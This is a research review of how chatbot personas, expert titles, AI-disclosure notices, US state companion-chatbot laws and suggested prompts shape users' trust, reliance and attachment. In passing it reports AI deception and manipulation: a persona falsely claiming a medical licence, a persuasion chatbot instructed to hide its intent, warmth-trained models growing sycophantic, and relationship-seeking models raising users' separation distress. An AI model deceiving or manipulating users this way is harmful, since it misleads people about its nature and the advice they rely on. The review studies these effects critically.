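The simplest ways to give a chatbot a role are a name and a job title. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, review several others, including technical vocabulary, emojis and the way a chatbot refers to its sources. Some cues backfire. In one study they cite, users were less likely to call a health chatbot competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital, perhaps because it sounded like their subordinate.

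A chatbot's appearance can also signal its role. The designers of a virtual assistant that promoted cancer screening first dressed it casually, expecting patients to respond well to a community health worker. According to *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant*, patients found the casual clothes unacceptable and preferred a white coat to scrubs.

An opening line such as "I've been looking forward to talking to you" suggests a companion with feelings. *How Human is AI?* (2026) notes that simulated emotion can give users the impression that a model really cares, and that one app advertises a "companion who cares". An organisation's brand is another cue, and a health department's chatbot takes on the department's reputation.

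Developers often present a chatbot as an expert so that people will trust it as they would a human professional. *Exploring health professionals' views on the depiction of conversational agents* observes that people trust health professionals, and that developers might use this to make health chatbots more appealing. Some personas may go further than their makers wanted. ICT&Health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* describes a Character.AI persona that claimed to hold a medical licence. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company over this in May 2026.

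Researchers propose that a role first shapes what users expect of the chatbot's competence and intentions, which then changes how they write to it. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its replies change too. The woman with the headache might type three keywords into a "symptom search tool" but tell a "health coach" about her sleep and her job, so she could get different advice from the same model.

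### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of presentation by showing three groups different videos. One video explained how language models produce text, one described the tasks they are good for, and one presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an ending, and each lasted less than five minutes. A fourth group saw no video.

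In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

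The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what it told them. Even so, they rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale on average.

Trust in the output of language models showed the opposite pattern. It was highest among people who saw the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest among those who saw the companion video (4.31). This doesn't fit well with the view that human-like cues sustain trust in chatbots. Calling a chatbot a companion may lead people to expect companionship more than reliable information.

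The second study, in August 2025, measured reliance. After watching the same videos, 604 new participants answered the eight two-option questions from Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations and sources, and were shown the fictional model Theta's answers as they did so. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. Every answer included an explanation but no source.

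Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences were not significant. Beliefs about the model's mind changed by half a point and trust also differed, but overall reliance did not visibly change. However, the trust ratings came from the earlier group of participants.

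The machine video's one effect was that its viewers agreed less often with self-contradicting answers (57% of the time, compared with 62% across all four groups). They agreed with consistent answers about as often as everyone else. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine helps people stay vigilant. That is a reasonable reading, but this vigilance improves accuracy only if self-contradicting answers are usually wrong. In this experiment half of them were wrong, so on two-option questions, following them less often would not raise accuracy. If 80% were wrong, following them five percentage points less often would raise accuracy on those questions by three points.

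The videos were also about language models in general, and participants watched them once, whereas a product can display its role on every screen. But the effect may fade with use. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities lower (5.41) than those who had not (5.83).

### One chatbot, three motives

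*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on the second step. In it, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told each person either that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, that it had no motives, or that it was manipulative. For 160 participants, the chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT. The other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple fixed rules.

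MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative agreed after talking to it.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
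| GPT-3: effective at giving advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective at giving advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, the description changed all three ratings significantly. Trustworthiness ratings differed by about 0.8 of a standard deviation between the "caring" and "manipulative" descriptions, which is large for a one-sentence introduction. With ELIZA, none of the three ratings differed significantly, because people found it so poor that a favorable description didn't help.

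The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which people who think a chatbot is caring write more warmly, the chatbot replies more warmly, and the belief grows stronger. To test this, they used two programs to score how positive or negative each message was, and looked for trends over the conversation. The negative version of the loop is fairly clear among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative. Their messages and the model's both grew more negative, by both measures.

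The evidence for an upward trend in tone is weak. Among people who thought the model was caring, its messages grew slightly more positive, but the change was significant on only one of the two measures, and the users' own messages showed no upward trend. Even the downward trends were small: a message's place in the conversation explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in its tone. With ELIZA, there was no trend among users who thought it was caring or among those who thought it was malicious, as one would expect from a program that can't pick up a user's mood.

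The loop is also hard to establish because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but analysed the trends by what people believed at the end. Someone may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative only after the conversation went badly, in which case the souring tone produced the belief.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to decide whether to follow specific advice, so the results show only that a description can change opinions and perhaps the tone of a conversation. Later experiments include such decisions and use much better models.

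### Telling people what the AI values

A company can also present its AI as having opinions. In Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues' *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), 149 people from India and the United States wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key. Three of the four groups first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", such as how important family, work and religion were to it. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

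Reliance here means the share of the finished text that came from the AI. It was 36.4% in the group that saw no chart and 23.8% in the group that saw the chart before anything else, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The other two groups filled in the values survey themselves before seeing the chart, and one of them saw its own answers beside the AI's. Both also relied on the AI less than the no-chart group did, but not significantly less. The average reduction across the three groups that saw the chart was 20%.

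I would be cautious about the headline.

Unlike the comparison group, the group with the significant result saw the chart and had not just answered 15 survey questions. The other two groups answered the questions first and showed no significant change, so some of the effect may come from the order of the tasks. The analysis also treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

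If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. The chart may have reminded people in a general way that the words were someone else's. Most of GPT-4o's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so people were not just rejecting opinions they disliked. But people whose own social values differed more from those in the chart used less of the AI's text, which suggests that the chart's content mattered too.

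No text in this experiment was right or wrong, so less reliance can't count as more appropriate reliance. Gao and colleagues wanted more individual writing, but the results were mixed. Texts on the same subject were less alike in the group that saw the chart first (a similarity score of 0.46, versus 0.53 without a chart), but the other two groups had higher scores, 0.58 and 0.60.

### A warm assistant that argues with experts

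Companies often give a chatbot a friendly manner and let it use information about the user. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested both features in an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants learned about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated.

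The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With some people it was warm, praising their question and using emojis. With some it tied its explanation to their job, studies or hobbies. Some people got both, and some got neither.

The plain version of the assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal context alone made the assistant's effect about 7 points smaller on the 100-point scale. With both, the assistant was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, which is not a significant difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade. The effects of warmth alone and personal context alone are not firmly established, because they were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers.

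Decisions hardly varied with the version of the assistant people used. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it moved towards the experts. The study had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance is large.

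Neither warmth nor personal context significantly changed trust in the assistant, possibly because people already found the plain version fairly warm (4.5 out of 7). People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less (a standardised coefficient of −0.14) but were more likely to follow it (0.18).

Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether warmth makes people follow mistakes. According to the paper, earlier work found that warmth made people accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain. Participants in this experiment had nothing at stake and may not have felt very uncertain.

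### Does an expert title add authority?

The largest direct test of a professional title found no benefit. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice, for example about chest discomfort. The adviser was a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as not built for clinical use. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the adviser, so everyone in the results had noticed the label.

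| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice, 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the person take it? 1 to 4 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

The human nurse did better than both chatbots, which did not differ significantly from each other. Given the margins of error, the AI nurse could still have been more credible than ChatGPT, but by less than a tenth of a point. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while equally accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12. This gap was wider for chest pain than for diet.

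Participants who had more doubts about doctors and more trust in their own judgement about health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18). There was no such link for ChatGPT.

This is still not a clean test of a title, because it compares an unknown nurse with a famous brand. ChatGPT's reputation may have influenced participants as much as the nurse's supposed training. To isolate the title's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same chatbot and call it a nurse in only one. Participants also judged advice given to somebody else. All the advice in the chest-pain and diet scenarios was accurate, so the experiment did not test whether a title makes people accept errors.

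Smaller studies suggest that medical personas can improve users' impressions of a chatbot. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* tested a chatbot that encourages Black women to attend breast cancer screening. A polite doctor persona scored highest for trust and intention to use, ahead of a fellow survivor persona. In *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) report that users found a health chatbot less usable when it was presented as a nursing student than as a doctor or nurse.

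People may also favor a chatbot that sounds like a doctor, even if it has no title. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts from two chatbots, Verity and Max. Max was preferred by 54%, which is not a statistically significant majority, but participants consistently described its language as doctor-like, and one mentioned its "big medicine name". Several saw advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient.

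Degachi and colleagues came closest to measuring what people do. Their 57 participants read a conversation about coffee and heart health in either a scientific or a friendly style. One of its three answers contained an error, and participants could click through to accurate source pages. The researchers report that persona design shows promise for influencing how often people open source pages, and that its effect on checking depends on how well people understand health information. Because each person saw only one wrong answer, the experiment had only 57 chances to observe overreliance.

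There is little evidence on expert titles. No experiment described here gave people the same right and wrong answers from a chatbot with and without a professional title, then counted how many of each they followed.

### Brands and declared interests

Naming the organisation behind a chatbot gives users information about its motives as well as its competence. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. On clear-cut cases, workers followed 90.5% of the right advice and 9.1% of the wrong advice from a chatbot presented as the health department's, so an authoritative brand need not lead to blind acceptance. However, these workers knew the subject, and the estimates are imprecise. Across all the chatbots, the odds of following right advice were 3.9 times those of following wrong advice, with a confidence interval from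 1.7 to 9.1.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

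Experience could correct a false impression of a chatbot, but only if people find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss science and logic questions with an AI adviser in five successive conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

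### What personas are good for

The usual argument for a persona is that it makes a chatbot pleasant and easy to use. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) says human-like behaviour can make conversations feel more natural, personal and engaging. In the experiment with three motives, people told that GPT-3 was caring were keener to talk to it again (4.52 out of 7, compared with 3.63 for people told it had no motives). Pataranutaporn and colleagues think believing that an AI is empathetic could help users in mental health treatment.

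People also differ in which chatbot character they prefer. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nißen and colleagues in which younger participants bonded more with expert-like health chatbots, while older participants reported better outcomes with peer-like ones. One woman who saw the breast cancer survivor persona liked "seeing a representation of myself".

A persona might even improve the answers by getting people to say more. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, users often left out details needed for a good answer. Degachi and colleagues cite research by Cox and Ooi (2022) in which the formality of a chatbot's language affected the quality of the sensitive health information people gave it. A persona that got the woman to mention her other symptoms could help her more than any warning label, but researchers would need to measure her final decision to know.

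Personas may also have harmful effects. MIT News notes that a flattering introduction could make a chatbot seem more capable than it is and lead people to follow bad advice. Some participants in the breast cancer study worried that the personas were a way to target or manipulate them. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to sound warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A companion that people want to return to can also be hard to leave, especially if its persona discourages users from saying goodbye.

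A chatbot can get most of the benefits through its manner, without claiming a profession. Based on Landrum and colleagues' figures, a company that dropped the title "AI nurse" would lose little or no credibility with the average user.

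## Do reminders that a chatbot is not a person protect users?

Several US states now forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. Twelve have passed laws requiring notices that companion chatbots, which companies offer for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship, are not human. These notices tell users what they are talking to, while a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warns that an answer may be wrong. Someone who knows that a companion is software can still follow its bad advice, or miss it badly when it is gone.

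Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot has modest effects on those who would otherwise think it was human. Most chatbot users already know this, and in two large experiments a label telling them so made no detectable difference. Neither experiment tested the kind of reminder New York requires, which repeats every three hours while someone talks to a companion chatbot.

### Twelve state laws and Article 50

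*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 state laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI system, some only at the start of a conversation and others through repeated or permanent notices. Washington's law goes furthest because it also requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states have that rule only for minors.

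Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

New York and California both set a three-hour interval between reminders, but for different groups of users. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) with the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025).

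| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, adults | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human |
| First notice, minors | Same as for adults | Always, if the company knows that the user is a minor |
| Reminder at least every three hours | All users | Known minors, together with a reminder to take a break |

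New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Users can't sue under it, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required the notices for every user, as in New York. The final version requires every app to tell its users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but an app whose companions are obviously AI might never have to tell an adult that they aren't human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain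 how to apply the "reasonable person" test. The law firm suggests that companies may want to show the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits.

California's rule for adults is therefore meant to prevent deception, while New York's has a broader aim. Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still begin to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. But someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would see the opening notice and never reach the three-hour reminder. Neither statute gives a reason for the three-hour interval.

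Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people who interact directly with their AI systems know they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) explains that Article 50 covers chatbots in general and doesn't prescribe a particular interface.

More rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress have also introduced bills that would require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals.

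### Bans on posing as a professional

Several of the 12 laws also bar companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional or as able to provide licensed care. Tobey and colleagues found similar restrictions in at least eight other state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Colorado's companion law also covers other professions, such as dietitians and lawyers.

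Tobey and colleagues see these bans as a response to concern that people trust AI too much when it appears to give professional advice. The evidence for this concern is thin, since the title "AI nurse" added no credibility in Landrum and colleagues' experiment. But a false claim to a licence can mislead people about more than the quality of the advice. In Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo notes that companion platforms don't have therapists' legal duties of confidentiality. A user who believed the claim might reveal secrets, wrongly assuming that the law required the platform to keep them confidential. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* adds that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis.

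These are arguments about honesty and safety, and they don't depend on whether a title makes the average person more likely to follow advice.

### What disclosure does to people who would be fooled

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on closeness. Students aged 18 to 35, mostly recruited through German universities, spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to a series of questions, a method psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers, which the researchers had collected in advance, came either from real people or from the language model PaLM 2 playing fictional students.

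In one part of the study, 334 people discussed personal subjects, such as their most treasured memory. The researchers told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

| | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness afterwards | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Increase in closeness during the exchange | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Average length of participants' replies, in words | 198 | 182 |
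| Self-disclosure score | 34.05 | 34.14 |

People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they still grew closer during the exchange, about 85% as much as the others did. They wrote shorter replies, which Kleinert and colleagues interpret as lower motivation. Their self-disclosure scores, based on counts of words about oneself, emotions and social life, didn't differ significantly.

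This comparison is better evidence about the effect of lying to users than about the effect of reminding them, because participants who didn't see the AI label were told that their partner was human. It does support a ban on telling users that a chatbot is human. When everyone believed that their partner was human, the AI's answers to the personal questions produced more closeness than real people's answers (4.48 against 3.85).

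The way a chatbot introduces itself may matter even to people who don't believe the introduction. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots with the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. The experiment is too small to be strong evidence, but if larger studies confirm the result, a notice that a companion is AI may not cancel the effect of its human name and manner.

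Disclosure can also change behaviour outside the laboratory. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform that used a voice chatbot. When the chatbot said it was a chatbot, drivers' response rates fell by about 11%. It is unclear whether this protected anyone, since the drivers may have missed useful offers of work.

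Labelling a message as AI-written can also make it seem less empathetic. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which an AI wrote every message, but people rated the ones labelled as human as more empathetic. In an experiment summarised by *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally felt more supported by AI responses than by human ones, but this advantage disappeared when they thought an AI had responded. When both were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

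### What it adds for people who already know

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice modelled on Article 50 in the week before the article took effect. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

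| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. Unlike the small trial with medical students, this experiment was large enough to rule out anything but a small effect, of at most 3.7 points in either direction. People also noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. The most likely explanation is that it told them nothing new, because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

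The added instructions, by contrast, gave people new information and roughly halved the chatbot's influence. People argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder. They did not necessarily reach better conclusions, because the questions were political ones without a right answer and the chatbot had been instructed to use facts and evidence. But the result suggests a different kind of notice for companion chatbots, one that discloses what the company has instructed them to do. Users might learn more from reading that a companion was instructed to keep them talking, for example, than from another reminder that it is software. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test this, and they caution that such disclosures depend on companies telling the truth and might lose their effect with repetition.

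Ibrahim and colleagues found the same lack of effect in a personal conversation. In their experiment on flattery, one group saw only the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human". This group trusted the chatbot about as much as people who saw no banner, felt about as understood and cared for, and was about as likely to want to use it again. They were also about as sure that they had been in the right in the conflict they discussed. On that last measure, the confidence intervals are consistent with a benefit of at most 0.15 of a standard deviation, which is small. Still, each person had only one conversation of eight messages with a chatbot that was new to them, and attachment takes longer to form.

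Research on longer-term chatbot users is less rigorous but suggests the same thing. Namvarpour and Chang (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports on more than a year of research by the institute Data & Society into chatbots as emotional support. The users its researchers spoke to generally knew they weren't talking to a human, and found comfort anyway. This research shows that people can become attached to a chatbot they know isn't human, but not whether regular reminders would have weakened that attachment, because nobody compared users who received reminders with users who didn't.

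Telling users that a chatbot is not human doesn't tell them whether it has a mind. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), visitors to places such as fairs and a museum chatted for 15 minutes with what they knew was an AI companion, and some asked it whether it had a mind or considered itself alive. Someone who wonders about that has not confused the chatbot with a person, so New York's notice doesn't answer the question. According to Higley's article, the New York notice also states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the published section doesn't require that statement.

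The chatbot's own behaviour may matter more than any notice above it. For example, a companion chatbot that says it missed the user conflicts with a label that says it is an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked for four weeks with models that varied in how relationship-seeking they were. Relationship-seeking models increased people's distress at separation by 6 percentage points and their sense that the AI understood them by 10 points. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a permanent AI label among its possible remedies, but also advises designers to consider names, backstories and simulated empathy.

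### Could reminders make things worse?

Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may fail to reduce users' attachment to chatbots and could hurt the most isolated users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. This is the main objection to reminders. It includes several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

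The best-supported claim is that people become attached to companions they know to be artificial. The research above supports it, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo had themselves found this among users of Replika, an app designed for relationships and clearly advertised as AI.

They also argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them. A reminder could then lead people to confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* offers some support, noting that human-like features in counselling chatbots sometimes reduce self-disclosure. But the experiments with labels don't fit the argument well. The German students disclosed about as much to a supposed AI as to a supposed human, and Warren-Smith's participants wrote more to the "human". Both experiments involved first meetings, so long-time users might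 react differently.

The claim about distress is based on what researchers call a bittersweet paradox, in which people get real comfort from a companion chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. Laestadius expects that a reminder could make someone who already feels alone feel lonelier. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving reminders to some companion users and not to others.

The most serious claim is that a reminder might contribute to suicide. Campos-Castillo worries that if a notice stresses that a companion can't be reached in this reality, a vulnerable user may want to leave this reality to join the companion. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a desire in a final message, but that doesn't show that a reminder would cause or strengthen the desire. In Kokal (2026), *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius adds that some Replika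 users described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. A predictable notice from the app might be much less upsetting than a companion that suddenly seems to be someone else. It might also matter whether the notice appears in a banner or the companion says it in its own voice. New York's law permits spoken or written notices.

Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about being a chatbot. The disagreement is about whether to interrupt users with reminders when they already know. This is hard to test by experiment because the people at greatest risk are in emotional crisis, and researchers would struggle to get ethical approval. The companies hold the relevant data, and Laestadius wants them to share it and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

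### Children, confused users and long conversations

One argument for keeping reminders is that these studies provide little evidence about how they affect children or people who are losing touch with reality. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems, and the two large experiments recruited adults through an online research platform for short chats.

Even if only 1% of an app's million users thought they were talking to a human, that would be 10,000 people. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants recognised the chatbot with or without the label, so there is no sign that the label corrected the few who were wrong. Some of them may have answered the survey carelessly.

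*Technological folie à deux* argues that the risk is higher for people whose mental health condition affects how they test their beliefs against reality or update them, or leaves them isolated. That is a good reason to protect them, but a reminder may not do so, because someone who has trouble updating a belief may also dismiss the reminder.

The argument for showing these reminders to children rests mostly on caution. California lawmakers set stronger rules for known minors than for adults, and an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has recommended such notices, according to Kokal. But the teenagers in Namvarpour and Chang's research also knew that their companions were artificial. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels and puts more weight on parental controls.

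Bores' argument about interrupting attachment applies best to long conversations, in which someone may gradually stop thinking about what they are talking to. The hypothesis is reasonable, but no data support it. None of these experiments repeated a reminder over days or weeks in a companion app, or measured whether people then spent less time in the app.

Researchers who agree that users know a chatbot isn't a person still disagree about what to show them and when. Oduro recommends regular reminders that explain the chatbot's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, and wants them to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could do the most harm in those exchanges, and want researchers to find out when to pause reminders. New York's three-hour rule requires the notice whatever the user is talking about, including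 suicidal thoughts.

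## How do example prompts and suggested questions steer a conversation?

A suggested query supplies the words of the user's own message, whereas notices and personas tell users something about the chatbot. Small changes in those words can change the answer without the user noticing. Companies mostly choose suggestions by predicting which ones people will click, but popular suggestions aren't necessarily useful. Researchers have also built tools that ask users to reflect or look further, with modest results so far. Clarifying questions make people more satisfied with a chatbot, but in an experiment with planted errors they also led people to accept more faulty answers.

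### Examples, follow-ups and clarifying questions

Suggested queries can be opening examples, shown before the first message, or clickable follow-ups, shown below an answer. Clicking either sends the company's words to the model as if the user had written them. When the chatbot asks a clarifying question, by contrast, the user supplies the information. The woman with the headache might see "Explain my symptoms" when she opens the app, then "Did the pain start suddenly?" from the chatbot, and finally the button about painkillers below its answer.

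Opening examples show newcomers what a chatbot is for, and they can also get a conversation started. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of the people who open a large chatbot product leave without starting a conversation. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company ByteDance, think that many users arrive with only a vague goal and a narrow idea of what the chatbot can do. Some who leave may have opened the app by mistake.

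A chatbot can't always do what it suggests, partly because the model that writes the suggestions is often not the one that answers them. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small, fast models write follow-ups for an Alibaba shopping assistant. More than a third of the suggestions from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini failed a check that the assistant could handle them and that a real shopper might ask them. After special training, a smaller model failed on about 5%. The study did not measure whether bad suggestions lead people to overestimate the assistant.

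### How a system chooses what to suggest

ByteDance's system, IceBreaker, writes opening questions for each user in four steps:

1. It collects short summaries of the user's past conversations.
2. A scoring model estimates which of those subjects the user is likely to return to. It learned this from cases in which people had come back to an earlier subject.
3. The system keeps the subjects that score above a threshold, which is higher for more active users.
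4. A language model writes a short list of questions about the remaining subjects.

The ranking happens mainly while the researchers train that language model. They have it write many candidate questions for a user. Another model predicts whether the user would click on each one and how many sessions would follow. A search program then combines the candidates into lists and scores each list:

value of a list = average predicted engagement + λ × variety

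Variety measures how much the questions differ in meaning, and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is 0.5, a list with engagement of 0.30 and variety of 0.20 scores 0.40, while a list with engagement of 0.27 and variety of 0.40 scores 0.47. The language model learns to produce lists like the higher-scoring one and to avoid ones that are less engaging, more repetitive or both. The company repeats the training as users' interests change.

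The formula doesn't account for whether a question is worth asking or whether the chatbot will answer it correctly, so a question about painkillers could outrank one about warning signs simply because people are more likely to click on it.

In a live test lasting more than a month, IceBreaker raised clicks on suggestions by about 9.4% compared with the previous system. It raised the share of users who started a conversation by only about 0.13% and the number of days users were active by about 0.18%. (The paper's abstract gives the figures for clicks and active days as percentages, but its results table gives them per thousand.) Unless very few people had clicked on suggestions before, most of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have started a conversation anyway. The suggestions therefore probably affected what people asked more than whether they asked anything.

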